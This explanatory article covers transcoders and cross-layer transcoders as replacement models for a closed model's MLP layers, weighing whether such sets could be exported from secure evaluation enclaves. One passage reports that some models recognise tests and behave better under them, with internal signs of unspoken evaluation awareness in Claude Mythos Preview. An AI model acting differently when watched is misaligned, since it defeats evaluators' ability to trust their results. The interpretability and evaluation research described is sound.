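# Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders as exportable replacements for a closed model's MLP layers

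## What does it mean to export a replacement model?

A transcoder is a neural network trained to imitate an MLP layer, one component of a language model, in a form that people can read more easily. Researchers who have a transcoder for every MLP layer can run the transcoders in place of the originals. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, call the result a replacement model. They built theirs at Anthropic, from Anthropic's own models, so nobody had to decide whether the transcoders could leave the company.

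Suppose a developer keeps a model closed, meaning that it sells access but does not publish the weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine what the model does. The developer lets outside researchers study the model inside a secure computing environment, where they train a set of transcoders covering every MLP layer. If the researchers then ask to take the transcoder files out of that environment, the developer has to decide whether to let them.

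The developer may well worry that a full set of substitutes might amount to a working copy of most of the network, since MLP layers hold most of the weights in a typical language model. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of a small 18-layer model, the replacement's top guess for the next piece of text matched the original's about half the time, so the copy was far from perfect but still reproduced a substantial part of the model's behavior.

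The researchers have a good reason to ask, though. Their findings rest on judgements about what a given feature (one hidden unit of a transcoder) responds to and does, and other groups need the same transcoders to check those judgements or build on them. Training a second set is only a partial substitute, because many features don't reappear. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared transcoders that started from different random numbers. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, only about 9,800 had a close counterpart in another training run. Checking a claim about one of the remaining 22,000 or so therefore requires the original transcoder.

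### Studying a closed model from outside

Most people reach a closed model through an API, which accepts text and returns text, along with at best the probabilities of a few likely continuations. Outsiders who want to look inside therefore study open models and hope that their findings carry over. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested that hope in *Surrogate Fidelity*. They gave eleven models a set of yes-or-no reading questions, then deleted one sentence at a time and measured how much each deletion shifted each model's answer. Between pairs of models, the answers correlated fairly well (a median r² of 0.72), and the effects of the deletions less well (0.45). Part of that gap comes from models agreeing on yes or no, and it narrows among questions that share a correct answer. Still, an open stand-in that gives the same answer as a closed model may well be relying on different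 sentences.

Safety evaluators have a more pressing reason to want access to a model's internals. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), from Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, says some models can tell a test from real use and may behave better in the test. When Anthropic examined the internal states of its model Claude Mythos Preview, it found unspoken signs of this awareness at a rate of 6.5%, while the model put the awareness into words at a rate of 0.8%. The paper suggests that outside evaluators could get this kind of access in isolated environments.

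Such environments now exist, at least as pilots. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything it holds in memory with keys that no software can read. The enclave also issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, so each side can check what will happen to its data before sending any. Code runs only after both sides approve it and agree on who receives the results. In the pilot, which Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August, the company's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered confidential test questions from outside organisations, and the evaluators never received the weights.

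Testing a model on questions requires only its text output, but interpretability also requires its activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran the roughly 744-billion-parameter model GLM-5.1 in an enclave with a tool that copies out activations layer by layer. Encryption made the job about a third slower, which is tolerable. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for the company that supplied the enclave platform, so they have a stake in the result. Neither pilot involved training transcoders, which takes much more computing than a single evaluation.

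An enclave only enforces the approval the two sides have given, so somebody still has to work out what a file would reveal. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a controlled exit that limits how much information about the model can leave, as part of a larger design whose measuring tools nobody has yet built. A table of test scores would pass through such an exit easily. A full set of transcoders is a much harder case, because researchers have trained those networks to imitate the layers the developer wants to protect.

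### The parts of a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running record at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a standard transformer alternates two kinds of layer. If *x* is the residual stream on entering a block, the block computes

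x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and passes x″ on to the next block. Nothing overwrites the stream. Each layer adds its output to what is already there, and this is why researchers can swap out one layer's contribution without touching the rest.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query vector and a key vector for every position, and it scores each earlier position by taking the dot product of the current position's query and the earlier position's key. It converts the scores into shares that add up to one. These shares, called the attention pattern, set how much information the current position takes from each earlier one. The model computes them separately for every prompt.

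An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. In its classic form, it multiplies its input vector by a matrix to get a much longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry (such as setting negative values to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries in the longer vector are the neurons. Each neuron detects one direction in the input and adds one direction to the output.

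In a simplified picture, given the prompt "The capital of France is", attention carries information about "capital" and "France" to the position of "is", and MLP layers then use the combination to retrieve the fact that the capital is Paris. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes roughly this division of labour. After the last block, the model compares the final vector with one stored vector for each token in its vocabulary and converts the resulting scores into next-token probabilities, such as 85% for "Paris" and small amounts for thousands of other tokens.

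At each position, an MLP layer turns one input vector into one output vector without using information from any other position. Anyone who can record enough of these input and output pairs can train a substitute. A transcoder doesn't replace the attention layers, so the replacement model has to get those from somewhere else.

### Why researchers replace neurons with features

Researchers use transcoders because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train a wider network in which only a few units are active at once, hoping that each unit will represent a single concept.

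A sparse autoencoder takes in an activation and learns to reproduce it from a few active features. A transcoder takes in an MLP layer's input and learns to produce its output, so it reproduces the layer's computation.

A sparse autoencoder trained on an MLP layer's output needs that layer to keep running, because the layer supplies its input. A transcoder needs only the layer's input, which the residual stream provides, so a researcher can replace the layer with the transcoder. Transcoder features seem to be no harder to interpret than autoencoder features. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) examined 50 random features of each kind from one layer of a 410-million-parameter model, without knowing which kind each was. They saw a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features.

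Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, a variant in which a feature can write to the outputs of later MLP layers as well as its own layer's output.

### Measuring how good a substitute is

Reconstruction error, also called fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), is the share of the variance in a layer's output that a transcoder fails to reproduce. Suppose the squared distances between a layer's outputs and their average add up to 200 over many tokens, and the squared distances between the transcoder's outputs and the layer's add up to 30. The reconstruction error is then 30/200, or 15%. A transcoder that always returned the average would have an error of 100%, and a worse one could exceed that. Ameisen and colleagues report an error of about 11.5% for their largest cross-layer transcoder on the 18-layer model and 21.7% for their largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

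L0 is the average number of features active per token, so it measures sparsity. If three tokens activate 80, 90 and 94 features, L0 is 88. The 18-layer model's transcoder had an L0 of 88 out of 10 million features, and Haiku's had an L0 of 235 out of 30 million. Allowing more active features usually makes reconstruction easier, so there is a tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy.

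The other measures are based on the whole model's predictions. Top-1 agreement is the percentage of prompts on which the replacement and the original have the same most likely next token. It can count a tiny error as a complete miss, because if the original gives "Paris" a probability of 40% and "Lyon" 39%, a slight change can reverse their order. Agreement also depends on the choice of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues measured their 50% on prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, which excludes the easiest tokens, where a replacement would presumably do better.

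KL divergence measures the difference between the two models' full probability distributions. It is the sum, over every possible token, of *p* × ln(*p/q*), where *p* is the original's probability for that token and *q* is the replacement's. It is zero when the predictions are identical. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, and the original gives them 80% and 20% while the replacement gives them 60% and 40%, the KL divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. Top-1 agreement would show no difference in this example, because both models favour the first token.

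Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the token that actually came next in the text, averaged over many tokens. Researchers look at how much it rises after the substitution. In the two-token example, if the first token came next, the loss rises from 0.22 to 0.51, an increase of 0.29. If the second came next, the loss falls by 0.69, and the replacement looks better than the original. A replacement can therefore differ from the original's predictions with little increase in loss, so KL divergence is the better guide to whether it is a copy. Published loss figures also depend on how many layers the researchers replaced. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced one MLP layer at a time, so their figures leave out the errors that build up when every layer is replaced.

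One replacement can reconstruct MLP outputs better than another and still give worse predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski built an alternative to transcoders for the MLP layers of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, by keeping only the most active original neurons and training a small linear correction on top. It had a much higher reconstruction error than the transcoders but a lower KL divergence. They conclude that part of what transcoders learn to reproduce has little bearing on the model's behaviour.

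### Three meanings of "copy"

Calling a full set of transcoders a copy of the MLPs could mean that it gives similar outputs, that it works by the same steps, or that it reveals the original weights. A substitute can give the same outputs without doing either of the other two. Suppose one layer of a toy network doubles a number and the next layer triples it. A substitute that multiplies by six always gives the right output, but it never computes the doubled number, and nobody could recover the 2 and the 3 from the 6.

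For any single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues can build a local replacement model, which freezes the original's attention patterns and adds back the transcoders' errors. Its outputs match the original's exactly on that prompt, but they warn that it may still use different mechanisms. To test mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which the two models compute in the same way, they disturb both models in the same way and check whether the effects match.

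A replacement model can produce poor outputs and still disclose some of the original's weights. Across 13 openly available transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found features whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron in the original MLP. A replacement built from such features could get about half of its next tokens wrong, because small errors compound over many layers, and its file would still contain recognisable pieces of the original. A developer therefore cannot use low top-1 agreement alone to show that an export doesn't leak weights.

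Developers and researchers also need different things from the exported file. A developer who fears that a rival will run its model for free should care mostly about whether the file reproduces the model's outputs, and one who wants to keep the learned parameters secret should care about whether it reveals the weights. Researchers need the transcoders to match the model's intermediate steps, because transcoders that predicted well through different steps would tell them very little about the model.

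## What is inside a full set of transcoders, and how large is it?

A transcoder has the same basic structure as a classic MLP layer, two matrices with a simple function between them. It usually has many more hidden units, but nearly all of them are zero for any given token. Depending on the design and the number of features, a full set can have half as many parameters as the MLP layers it approximates, or fifty times as many.

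### Per-layer transcoders

Other researchers had suggested transcoders before, but Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to work the idea out in detail. Their version imitates one layer at a time. If *x* is the MLP layer's input, the transcoder computes

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

ŷ = Dz + b′

*E* is the encoder, a matrix with one row per feature. Multiplying it by *x* gives each feature a score for how strongly the input points in that feature's direction, and the bias *b* shifts the scores. ReLU sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, giving the feature activations *z*. *D* is the decoder, with one column per feature. The output *ŷ* is the sum of those columns, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a fixed vector *b′*.

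Suppose a feature's encoder row is (1, 0), its bias is −1 and its decoder column is (0, 2). On the input (3, 5) its score is 3 − 1 = 2, so the feature adds 2 × (0, 2) = (0, 4) to the output. On the input (0, 5) its score is −1, so it adds nothing.

To train the transcoder, researchers run the original model on a large amount of text and record the layer's input *x* and output *y* at each token. They then adjust the matrices and biases to reduce

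‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the layer's real output and the transcoder's imitation of it. The second penalizes activity, which pushes the transcoder towards using few features, and researchers choose λ to set the strength of this penalty. The original layer's weights do not appear in the formula, so outside researchers could in principle train a full set without access to them.

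Penalizing total activity also shrinks the activations of features that should be strongly active. Later designs mostly avoid this by determining which features are active separately from how active they are. A TopK transcoder keeps the *K* highest scores and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU transcoder learns a threshold for each feature and passes on a score unchanged if it exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 2, a score of 1.5 becomes 0 and a score of 3 stays 3.

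Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a third matrix. Their skip transcoder computes

ŷ = Dz + b′ + Sx

where *S* is a square matrix that acts on every input, whichever features are active. Their reason was a limit on what a few features can do. With 50 features active, a plain transcoder's output can respond to small changes in the input along at most 50 independent directions, whereas an MLP layer can respond along many more. The skip matrix handles the part of the layer's behaviour that is roughly linear and leaves the features to handle the rest. In Pythia 160M, a small open model, patching in a plain transcoder raised the model's loss by 1.23%, and patching in a skip transcoder of the same size raised it by 0.73%.

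Researchers disagree about whether the skip matrix is worth having. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, found that it lowered reconstruction error and that fewer features were needed to account for a given share of the model's output. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, reporting on a joint replication by researchers at five organisations, also saw lower reconstruction error, but the features of skip transcoders generally explained less of how the model reached its output. They suspect that the skip matrix passes along errors from earlier layers.

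### Cross-layer transcoders

A model often carries one concept through several layers, and a per-layer set then tends to learn a near-duplicate feature at each of them. The cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, which Ameisen and colleagues used for their replacement models, has features that read at one layer and can write at many. For layer *n* it computes

aₙ = JumpReLU(Eₙxₙ)

ŷₙ = D₁→ₙa₁ + D₂→ₙa₂ + … + Dₙ→ₙaₙ

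Here *aₙ* holds the activations of the features that read at layer *n*, and D₂→ₙ is the decoder that carries layer 2's features to the MLP output at layer *n*. The imitation of layer 3's output is therefore the sum of contributions from features that read at layers 1, 2 and 3. In a 26-layer model, a feature that reads at layer 1 has 26 decoder vectors, one for each layer it can write to.

Because layers share features, researchers have to train the whole CLT at once. The loss adds up the squared errors of all the layers, ‖y₁ − ŷ₁‖² + ‖y₂ − ŷ₂‖² + …, and then adds a sparsity penalty for each feature of

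λ tanh(c × ‖d‖ × a)

where *a* is the feature's activation, ‖d‖ is the length of all its decoder vectors laid end to end, and *c* is a constant. The tanh function rises steeply from zero and levels off at one. If c × ‖d‖ is 1, an activation of 0.1 costs about 0.1λ, an activation of 3 costs 0.995λ, and an activation of 30 costs barely more than that. So the penalty comes close to simply counting the active features. The decoder length is there because training could otherwise cut the penalty for free, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoders to compensate.

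These losses all compare the transcoders with the original model layer by layer, and none measures whether the whole replacement model predicts the right next token. However, McDougall and colleagues trained a few of their transcoders for a short extra phase that also penalised KL divergence from the original model's predictions.

### What an exported file holds

For each layer, an exported per-layer set would contain an encoder, a decoder and two bias vectors, plus a list of thresholds if it uses JumpReLU and a skip matrix if it has a skip connection. An exported cross-layer transcoder (CLT) would contain one encoder per layer and one decoder for every pair of layers it connects. Either kind also needs a short configuration file that specifies where in the model each transcoder reads and writes.

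The file would not contain the attention layers, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output, or the normalisation weights that rescale the residual stream before each layer. It would not contain the original MLP matrices either, although some features may closely match individual neurons. The recorded activations can stay in the secure environment, and the researchers can delete them after training.

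Researchers usually also publish the passages of text that activate each feature in a set most strongly. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, ask anyone who adds a new set to their software library to upload these passages, because people use them to work out what a feature means. Passages from a public dataset reveal little, but Ameisen and colleagues trained their CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku on a mix of pretraining and finetuning data. If a developer let outsiders train a CLT on its own data of this kind, the top passages could include excerpts from its private training data, so the developer would need to review them separately from the matrices.

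### Counting the parameters

Biases and thresholds add very little, so the size of a set depends almost entirely on its matrices. Each feature in a per-layer transcoder has one encoder vector and one decoder vector, and both are as long as the residual stream is wide. The total is

2 × layers × width × features per layer

Most recent open models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has three vectors. Two of them read the input, the layer multiplies the two results together (after applying a nonlinear function to one of them), and the third vector writes the output. The original MLP layers therefore hold

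3 × layers × width × neurons per layer

A per-layer set is smaller than the layers it imitates if it has fewer than one and a half features per neuron.

Gemma 3 27B, the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, has 62 layers, a width of 5,376 and 21,504 neurons per layer, according to Shabalin and Piotrowski. Its MLP layers hold about 21.5 billion parameters (3 × 62 × 5,376 × 21,504), which is most of the model. Google has published sets of per-layer transcoders for it in two sizes. The smaller has 16,384 features per layer and about 11 billion parameters. The larger has 262,144 features per layer and about 175 billion parameters, more than six times as many as the whole model. Skip matrices add 5,376² parameters per layer, or 1.8 billion in all. At two bytes per parameter, the larger set takes up about 350 gigabytes and the original MLP layers about 43.

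A CLT grows much faster with depth. In a model with *L* layers, a feature at the first layer has *L* decoder vectors, a feature at the second has *L* − 1, and so on down to one at the last layer. The CLT therefore has L(L + 1)/2 decoder matrices. Going from 26 layers to 52 raises the number from 351 to 1,378, nearly a fourfold increase.

Gemma 2 2B, an older and smaller Google model, has 26 layers and a width of 2,304. One open CLT for it has 16,384 features at each layer. The CLT's encoders have about 1 billion parameters (26 × 2,304 × 16,384) and its decoders about 13.2 billion (351 × 2,304 × 16,384), compared with 1.7 billion in the original MLP layers. A per-layer set with the same number of features would have about 2 billion. The table uses the same arithmetic for other open sets and excludes skip matrices.

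| Model | Parameters in its MLP layers | Substitute | Parameters in the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.5 billion | Per-layer, 16,384 features per layer | 11 billion |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.5 billion | Per-layer, 262,144 features per layer | 175 billion |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.7 billion | CLT, 16,384 features per layer | 14 billion |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.7 billion | CLT, 2.5 million features in total | about 84 billion |
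| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.8 billion | CLT, 65,536 features per layer | 20 billion |

By the same formula, a CLT for Gemma 3 27B with 262,144 features per layer would need about 2.8 trillion parameters. Ameisen and colleagues argue that the extra parameters are worthwhile because a CLT needs far fewer features than a per-layer set to reach the same quality. With equal training compute, their CLTs matched per-layer sets on some measures and did better on others. Lindsey and colleagues tried to shrink the CLT by making features share decoder weights. The smaller CLT did about as well as a per-layer set with the same number of parameters, and after they added a skip matrix, it roughly matched an ordinary CLT of the same size.

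All of these figures come from dense models, which use every neuron for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer divides a much larger pool of neurons into groups and uses only a few groups per token. Qwen 3.5 35B, an open model from Alibaba, has 40 layers, a width of 2,048 and 131,584 neurons per layer, so its MLP layers hold about 32 billion parameters. A per-layer set with 262,144 features per layer would hold 43 billion, about a third more than the MLP layers, and one with 16,384 would hold 2.7 billion, about a twelfth as many as the MLP layers. If a closed model is a mixture of experts, a full set could easily be much smaller than the layers it replaces, which matters for any export limit based on file size.

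### What it costs to run a set

Running a large set takes less compute than expected for its size, because the decoders only process the active features. The encoders still have to score every feature to determine which are active.

In the smaller Gemma 2 2B CLT, the encoders take about 1 billion multiplications per token. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured an average of nine active features per token at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. If every layer has nine, 234 features are active, each writing to 13.5 layers on average, and the decoders need only about 7 million multiplications. The original MLP layers need about 1.7 billion, so this CLT does less arithmetic than they do, despite having more than eight times as many parameters. In the larger Gemma 3 27B set, the encoders alone take 87 billion multiplications per token, four times as many as that model's MLP layers.

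Skipping inactive features reduces running time less than it reduces arithmetic, because the processor has to fetch each active feature's decoder vectors from memory, which can take longer than multiplying them. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) compared looking up only the active features with multiplying by the whole decoder matrix. For a CLT with a width of 2,048 and 32 times that many features, the lookup was faster only when fewer than about 100 features were active.

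A full set of transcoders can run in less memory than the parameter counts imply. The circuit-tracer library keeps the decoders on disk and loads them only when needed. Hanna and colleagues say that a model with its transcoders then takes up about as much memory as the model alone.

### What it costs to train a set

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) gives a simple estimate for per-layer sets. Running the original model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and training the transcoders takes about six. With *N* parameters in the original, *P* in the set and *T* training tokens, the total is

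2NT + 6PT

For a model with 7.6 billion parameters, a set with about 32,000 features per layer, and 380 million tokens, this comes to 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations. For the larger Gemma 3 27B set, it comes to about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations per billion tokens.

Ameisen and colleagues estimated the compute needed to train CLTs on two open models. A CLT for Gemma 2 2B with 2 million features and 1 billion training tokens would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. One for Gemma 2 9B with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens would take 6.9 × 10²¹ operations, or about 3,844 H100-hours, which is 20 days on a server with eight chips. At the same rate, the larger Gemma 3 27B set would take about 600 H100-hours per billion tokens.

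Anthropic's largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's dimensions, so outsiders can't accurately calculate how much compute the training took. If Haiku had the same depth and width as Gemma 2 9B, the total would be roughly 120,000 H100-hours, based on six times the features and about five times the tokens of the Gemma estimate. That is a lot of compute to request inside someone else's secure environment, though still little compared with what it takes to train a leading model.

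A university group can train a smaller set. Draye and colleagues trained their CLT for Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, on 300 million tokens in 17 hours with eight H100 GPUs.

Training even a modest CLT requires several chips because it takes so much memory. Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps two extra numbers for every parameter, and Lindsey and colleagues found that these generally need higher precision than the parameters themselves. For the 14-billion-parameter CLT on Gemma 2 2B, the parameters and the extra numbers would together take up about 140 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on a standard H100.

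Storage could be an even bigger problem. Training needs the input and output of every MLP layer at every token. For Llama 3.2 1B, that means 16 layers × 2 vectors × 2,048 numbers × 2 bytes, or about 131 kilobytes per token. A billion tokens would fill 131 terabytes, consistent with Lindsey and colleagues' figure of more than 130. The same calculation for Gemma 3 27B gives about 1.3 petabytes. Draye and colleagues cut their storage from about 20 terabytes to about 4 by rounding each number to one byte and compressing the result, but this introduced a 12.5% error in the stored activations.

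Researchers can avoid most of this storage by computing activations as they go and discarding them after use. But then they can't follow the standard practice of shuffling tokens from across the whole dataset. Ameisen and colleagues found that training without shuffling gave significantly worse results. Lindsey and colleagues found that it made training less stable but had little effect on the finished transcoders, and they suspect that large batches make shuffling less important. If that holds for large models, a secure environment wouldn't need a petabyte of disk space for activations.

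### Open sets and tools

Gemma Scope 2 is the main open example of full transcoder sets for models of several sizes. It covers the pretrained and chat versions of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer of every model has per-layer transcoders with 16,384 and 262,144 features, each with and without a skip matrix and at two levels of sparsity. Only the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, have CLTs. McDougall and colleagues reduced the compute needed to train these CLTs by starting from features that the per-layer transcoders had learned.

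The release also includes sparse autoencoders for every layer and models that reconstruct activations at four layers together. Google DeepMind (2025) said in its announcement of *Gemma Scope 2* that producing the release involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than 1 trillion parameters.

Several other open models have full sets. Hanna and colleagues list per-layer sets for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and the dense Qwen 3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They also list CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. BluelightAI, a company that builds interpretability tools, has published CLTs for the Qwen 3 family, and Jakob Hansen says these CLTs work with circuit-tracer.

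Of the two main software libraries, CLT-Forge trains CLTs, collects the text that activates each feature and can use a language model to describe what the feature responds to. The other, circuit-tracer, takes a finished set and traces which features led to a given prediction. It also lets the user turn features up or down and see how the prediction changes. In one demonstration, Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed the model's features for Texas and boosted those for California, the most likely answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

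Loading a replacement model in circuit-tracer requires both the transcoder set and the original model. Someone who received an exported set for a closed model would have only the transcoders.

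## How much of the original's behaviour survives when every MLP is replaced?

Replacing every MLP layer with transcoders changes many of a model's predictions, although replacing just one barely changes them. The most informative result for a language model is still from Ameisen and colleagues, whose replacement agreed with their 18-layer model on about half of a set of moderately hard prompts. Higher figures, up to 98.7%, probably come from replacement models that relied partly on the original.

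### One layer at a time

A single transcoder usually does little harm, like the plain one that raised Pythia 160M's loss by 1.23%.

The same is true of image models. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with a short text description of each possible class. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) trained CLTs on CLIP's image encoder, a 12-layer transformer that treats patches of the image as tokens. With only the last MLP layer replaced, CLIP classified 80.5% of photographs correctly on a test with 100 categories, compared with 80.4% for the original. The KL divergence between the two was 0.007.

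The model is robust to replacing a single MLP partly because a flawed contribution to the residual stream leaves everything the other layers wrote in place. The replacement also receives the same input as the original MLP would, because everything before it is unchanged.

### Why errors compound

Researchers normally train each transcoder on activations recorded from the original model. In a full replacement, however, the transcoder at layer 5 reads a residual stream that the transcoders at layers 1 to 4 have already distorted. Suppose *x* is the clean input to a layer, *e* is the error it inherits, *M* is the original MLP and *T* is the transcoder. The error in the layer's output is then

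T(x + e) − M(x) = [T(x) − M(x)] + [T(x + e) − T(x)]

The first bracket is the transcoder's own error on a clean input, which training reduces and published reconstruction errors measure. The second bracket is the effect of the inherited error. Standard training doesn't account for this effect, so a transcoder with a very low reconstruction error could still respond badly to the inputs it gets in a full replacement.

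A small inherited error can have a large effect because features switch on and off. If a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 2 and its score should be 2.1, an error of −0.2 reduces its activation from 2.1 to zero. Attention can also spread the error from one token to another, because each head computes its attention pattern from the distorted residual stream and may take information from the wrong position.

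As a toy example, suppose each of 18 transcoders adds an error of length 1, and each block makes the error it inherits 10% longer. If all the errors point in the same direction, the final error has a length of about 46, compared with 18 without that growth. If they point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the final length is about 12, compared with about 4 without the growth.

Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, separated these effects in ESM2-8M, a small six-layer model that reads proteins as sequences of amino acids. They ran their CLT in three ways:

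- The CLT reads the original's clean residual stream at every layer, so no error is passed on.
- The CLT reads a stream that contains its own earlier errors, but the attention outputs come from a separate run of the original.
- The CLT and the attention layers both work from the distorted stream, as in an ordinary replacement model.

Performance was best with the clean stream. It was much worse when attention also read the distorted stream than when the original model supplied the attention outputs. Much of the damage in a full replacement therefore seems to pass through attention, even though the attention layers are unchanged.

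The paper's headline result is that the CLT recovers 82–89% of the original's performance. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) for identifying protein families was 0.82, compared with the original's 0.92. The correlation between its predictions of mutation effects and laboratory measurements was 0.41, compared with 0.50 for the original. Both results used attention outputs from the original, which someone with only the exported files would not have.

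Chatzoudis and colleagues measured how CLIP's accuracy falls as more of its 12 MLP layers are replaced, starting from the last. Accuracy was 80.4% with the last five layers replaced, 75.4% with the last nine, and 68.9% with all 12. Replacing the early layers probably lowers accuracy so much because errors introduced there have more layers left in which to grow.

Another test replaced the MLPs at only one token position, the one whose final vector CLIP uses to classify the image. Accuracy stayed at 80.9% even with all 12 layers replaced. The image patches still went through the original MLPs, so attention could collect undistorted information from them. A language model's next-token prediction similarly depends on what attention collects from earlier positions, and replacing the MLPs at every position distorts all of that information.

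Small differences in reconstruction error can matter a lot once they compound. The table shows results on the 100-category test for two versions of CLIP, with CLTs that select their active features in different ways. "Signed TopK" keeps the scores furthest from zero, including negative ones.

| Size of image patch | Feature selection | Reconstruction error | Original accuracy | Accuracy with all MLPs replaced |
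|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | JumpReLU | 5.0% | 84.3% | 83.1% |
| 16 pixels | TopK | 5.5% | 84.3% | 80.9% |
| 16 pixels | Signed TopK | 9.2% | 84.3% | 70.8% |
| 32 pixels | JumpReLU | 10.2% | 80.4% | 71.6% |
| 32 pixels | TopK | 10.1% | 80.4% | 68.9% |
| 32 pixels | Signed TopK | 15.0% | 80.4% | 60.3% |

In the 16-pixel version, the signed TopK design has less than twice the reconstruction error of the JumpReLU design but loses about eleven times as much accuracy (13.6 points compared with 1.2). In the best result, a full replacement kept nearly all of the original's accuracy. The test was favourable, though, because the CLTs were tested on the same kind of images they were trained on, and the model only has to pick one of 100 labels. A language model has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens at every step.

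### The 18-layer language model

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with between 300,000 and 10 million features on their 18-layer model. The model has no MLP in its first layer, so each CLT replaced 17 MLP layers. They then ran the model with these replacements, without correcting for errors and with attention working as usual. The largest CLT agreed with the original model 50% of the time, and smaller ones agreed less often.

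The 50% figure applies only to tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The prompts are short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, with books removed. One prompt, from a patent describing an optical fiber, ends with "optically", and the next word is "coupled". Another, from film dialogue, ends with "Good", and the next word is "luck".

The 50% agreement rate shouldn't be quoted as the rate on ordinary text, because of which tokens it excludes. Excluding easy tokens probably lowers it. Excluding tokens the original got wrong pushes it up, because the original often gave several options similar probabilities on those tokens, and a small error could change its choice. As an invented example, suppose the original is right and confident on 35 of 100 tokens of ordinary text, right but less confident on 20, and wrong on 45. If the replacement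 agrees on 95% of the first group, 50% of the second and 40% of the third, it agrees on about 61% overall. If it agrees on only 20% of the third group, the total falls to about 52%.

Ameisen and colleagues report no whole-model agreement rate for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their largest CLT for Haiku has nearly twice the reconstruction error of the one for the 18-layer model (21.7% compared with 11.5%), which suggests that a full replacement would agree with the original less often. This is weak evidence because the two models had different training and, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found with their pruned neurons, a higher reconstruction error doesn't always mean worse predictions.

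An average also hides large differences between kinds of text. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals. When they traced how Haiku processed it, almost everything at the scrambled tokens was reconstruction error. They think transcoders miss part of a model's computation because they have too few features to cover every concept the model represents. If so, a full replacement would probably lose rare knowledge first, and a test on everyday prose would hardly show the loss.

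### CLTs compared with per-layer sets

In the 18-layer model, CLTs agreed with the original more often than per-layer sets with the same number of features did. This comparison favours CLTs, because at this depth they have about five times as many parameters as those per-layer sets.

One reason for the gap seems to be that information passes through fewer features in a CLT. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues traced influence from the input tokens to the output, and the average path had 2.3 steps in the CLT and 3.7 in the per-layer set. For another prompt, they measured how much of the influence on each step came from features or the input rather than from reconstruction errors. The shares were similar, at 80% for the CLT and 78% for the per-layer set. But the share of influence they could trace all the way back to the input without going through an error was 61% for the CLT and 37% for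 the per-layer set.

Multiplying the shares along a path gives roughly the same results, 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40. The close match is partly luck, because the path lengths come from a different prompt. But the calculation shows how two sets that are about equally good at each step can give very different results when one has longer paths.

CLTs don't outperform per-layer sets in every model. In ESM2-8M, with attention outputs supplied by the original, the CLT scored 0.82 on protein families and the per-layer set scored 0.50. But when Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced every MLP layer in the 32-pixel version of CLIP, the per-layer set reached 70.1% accuracy and the CLT reached 68.9%. The per-layer set also did better on two other image datasets. A developer can't assume that a per-layer set is a poor copy just because Ameisen and colleagues' per-layer sets did worse than their CLTs.

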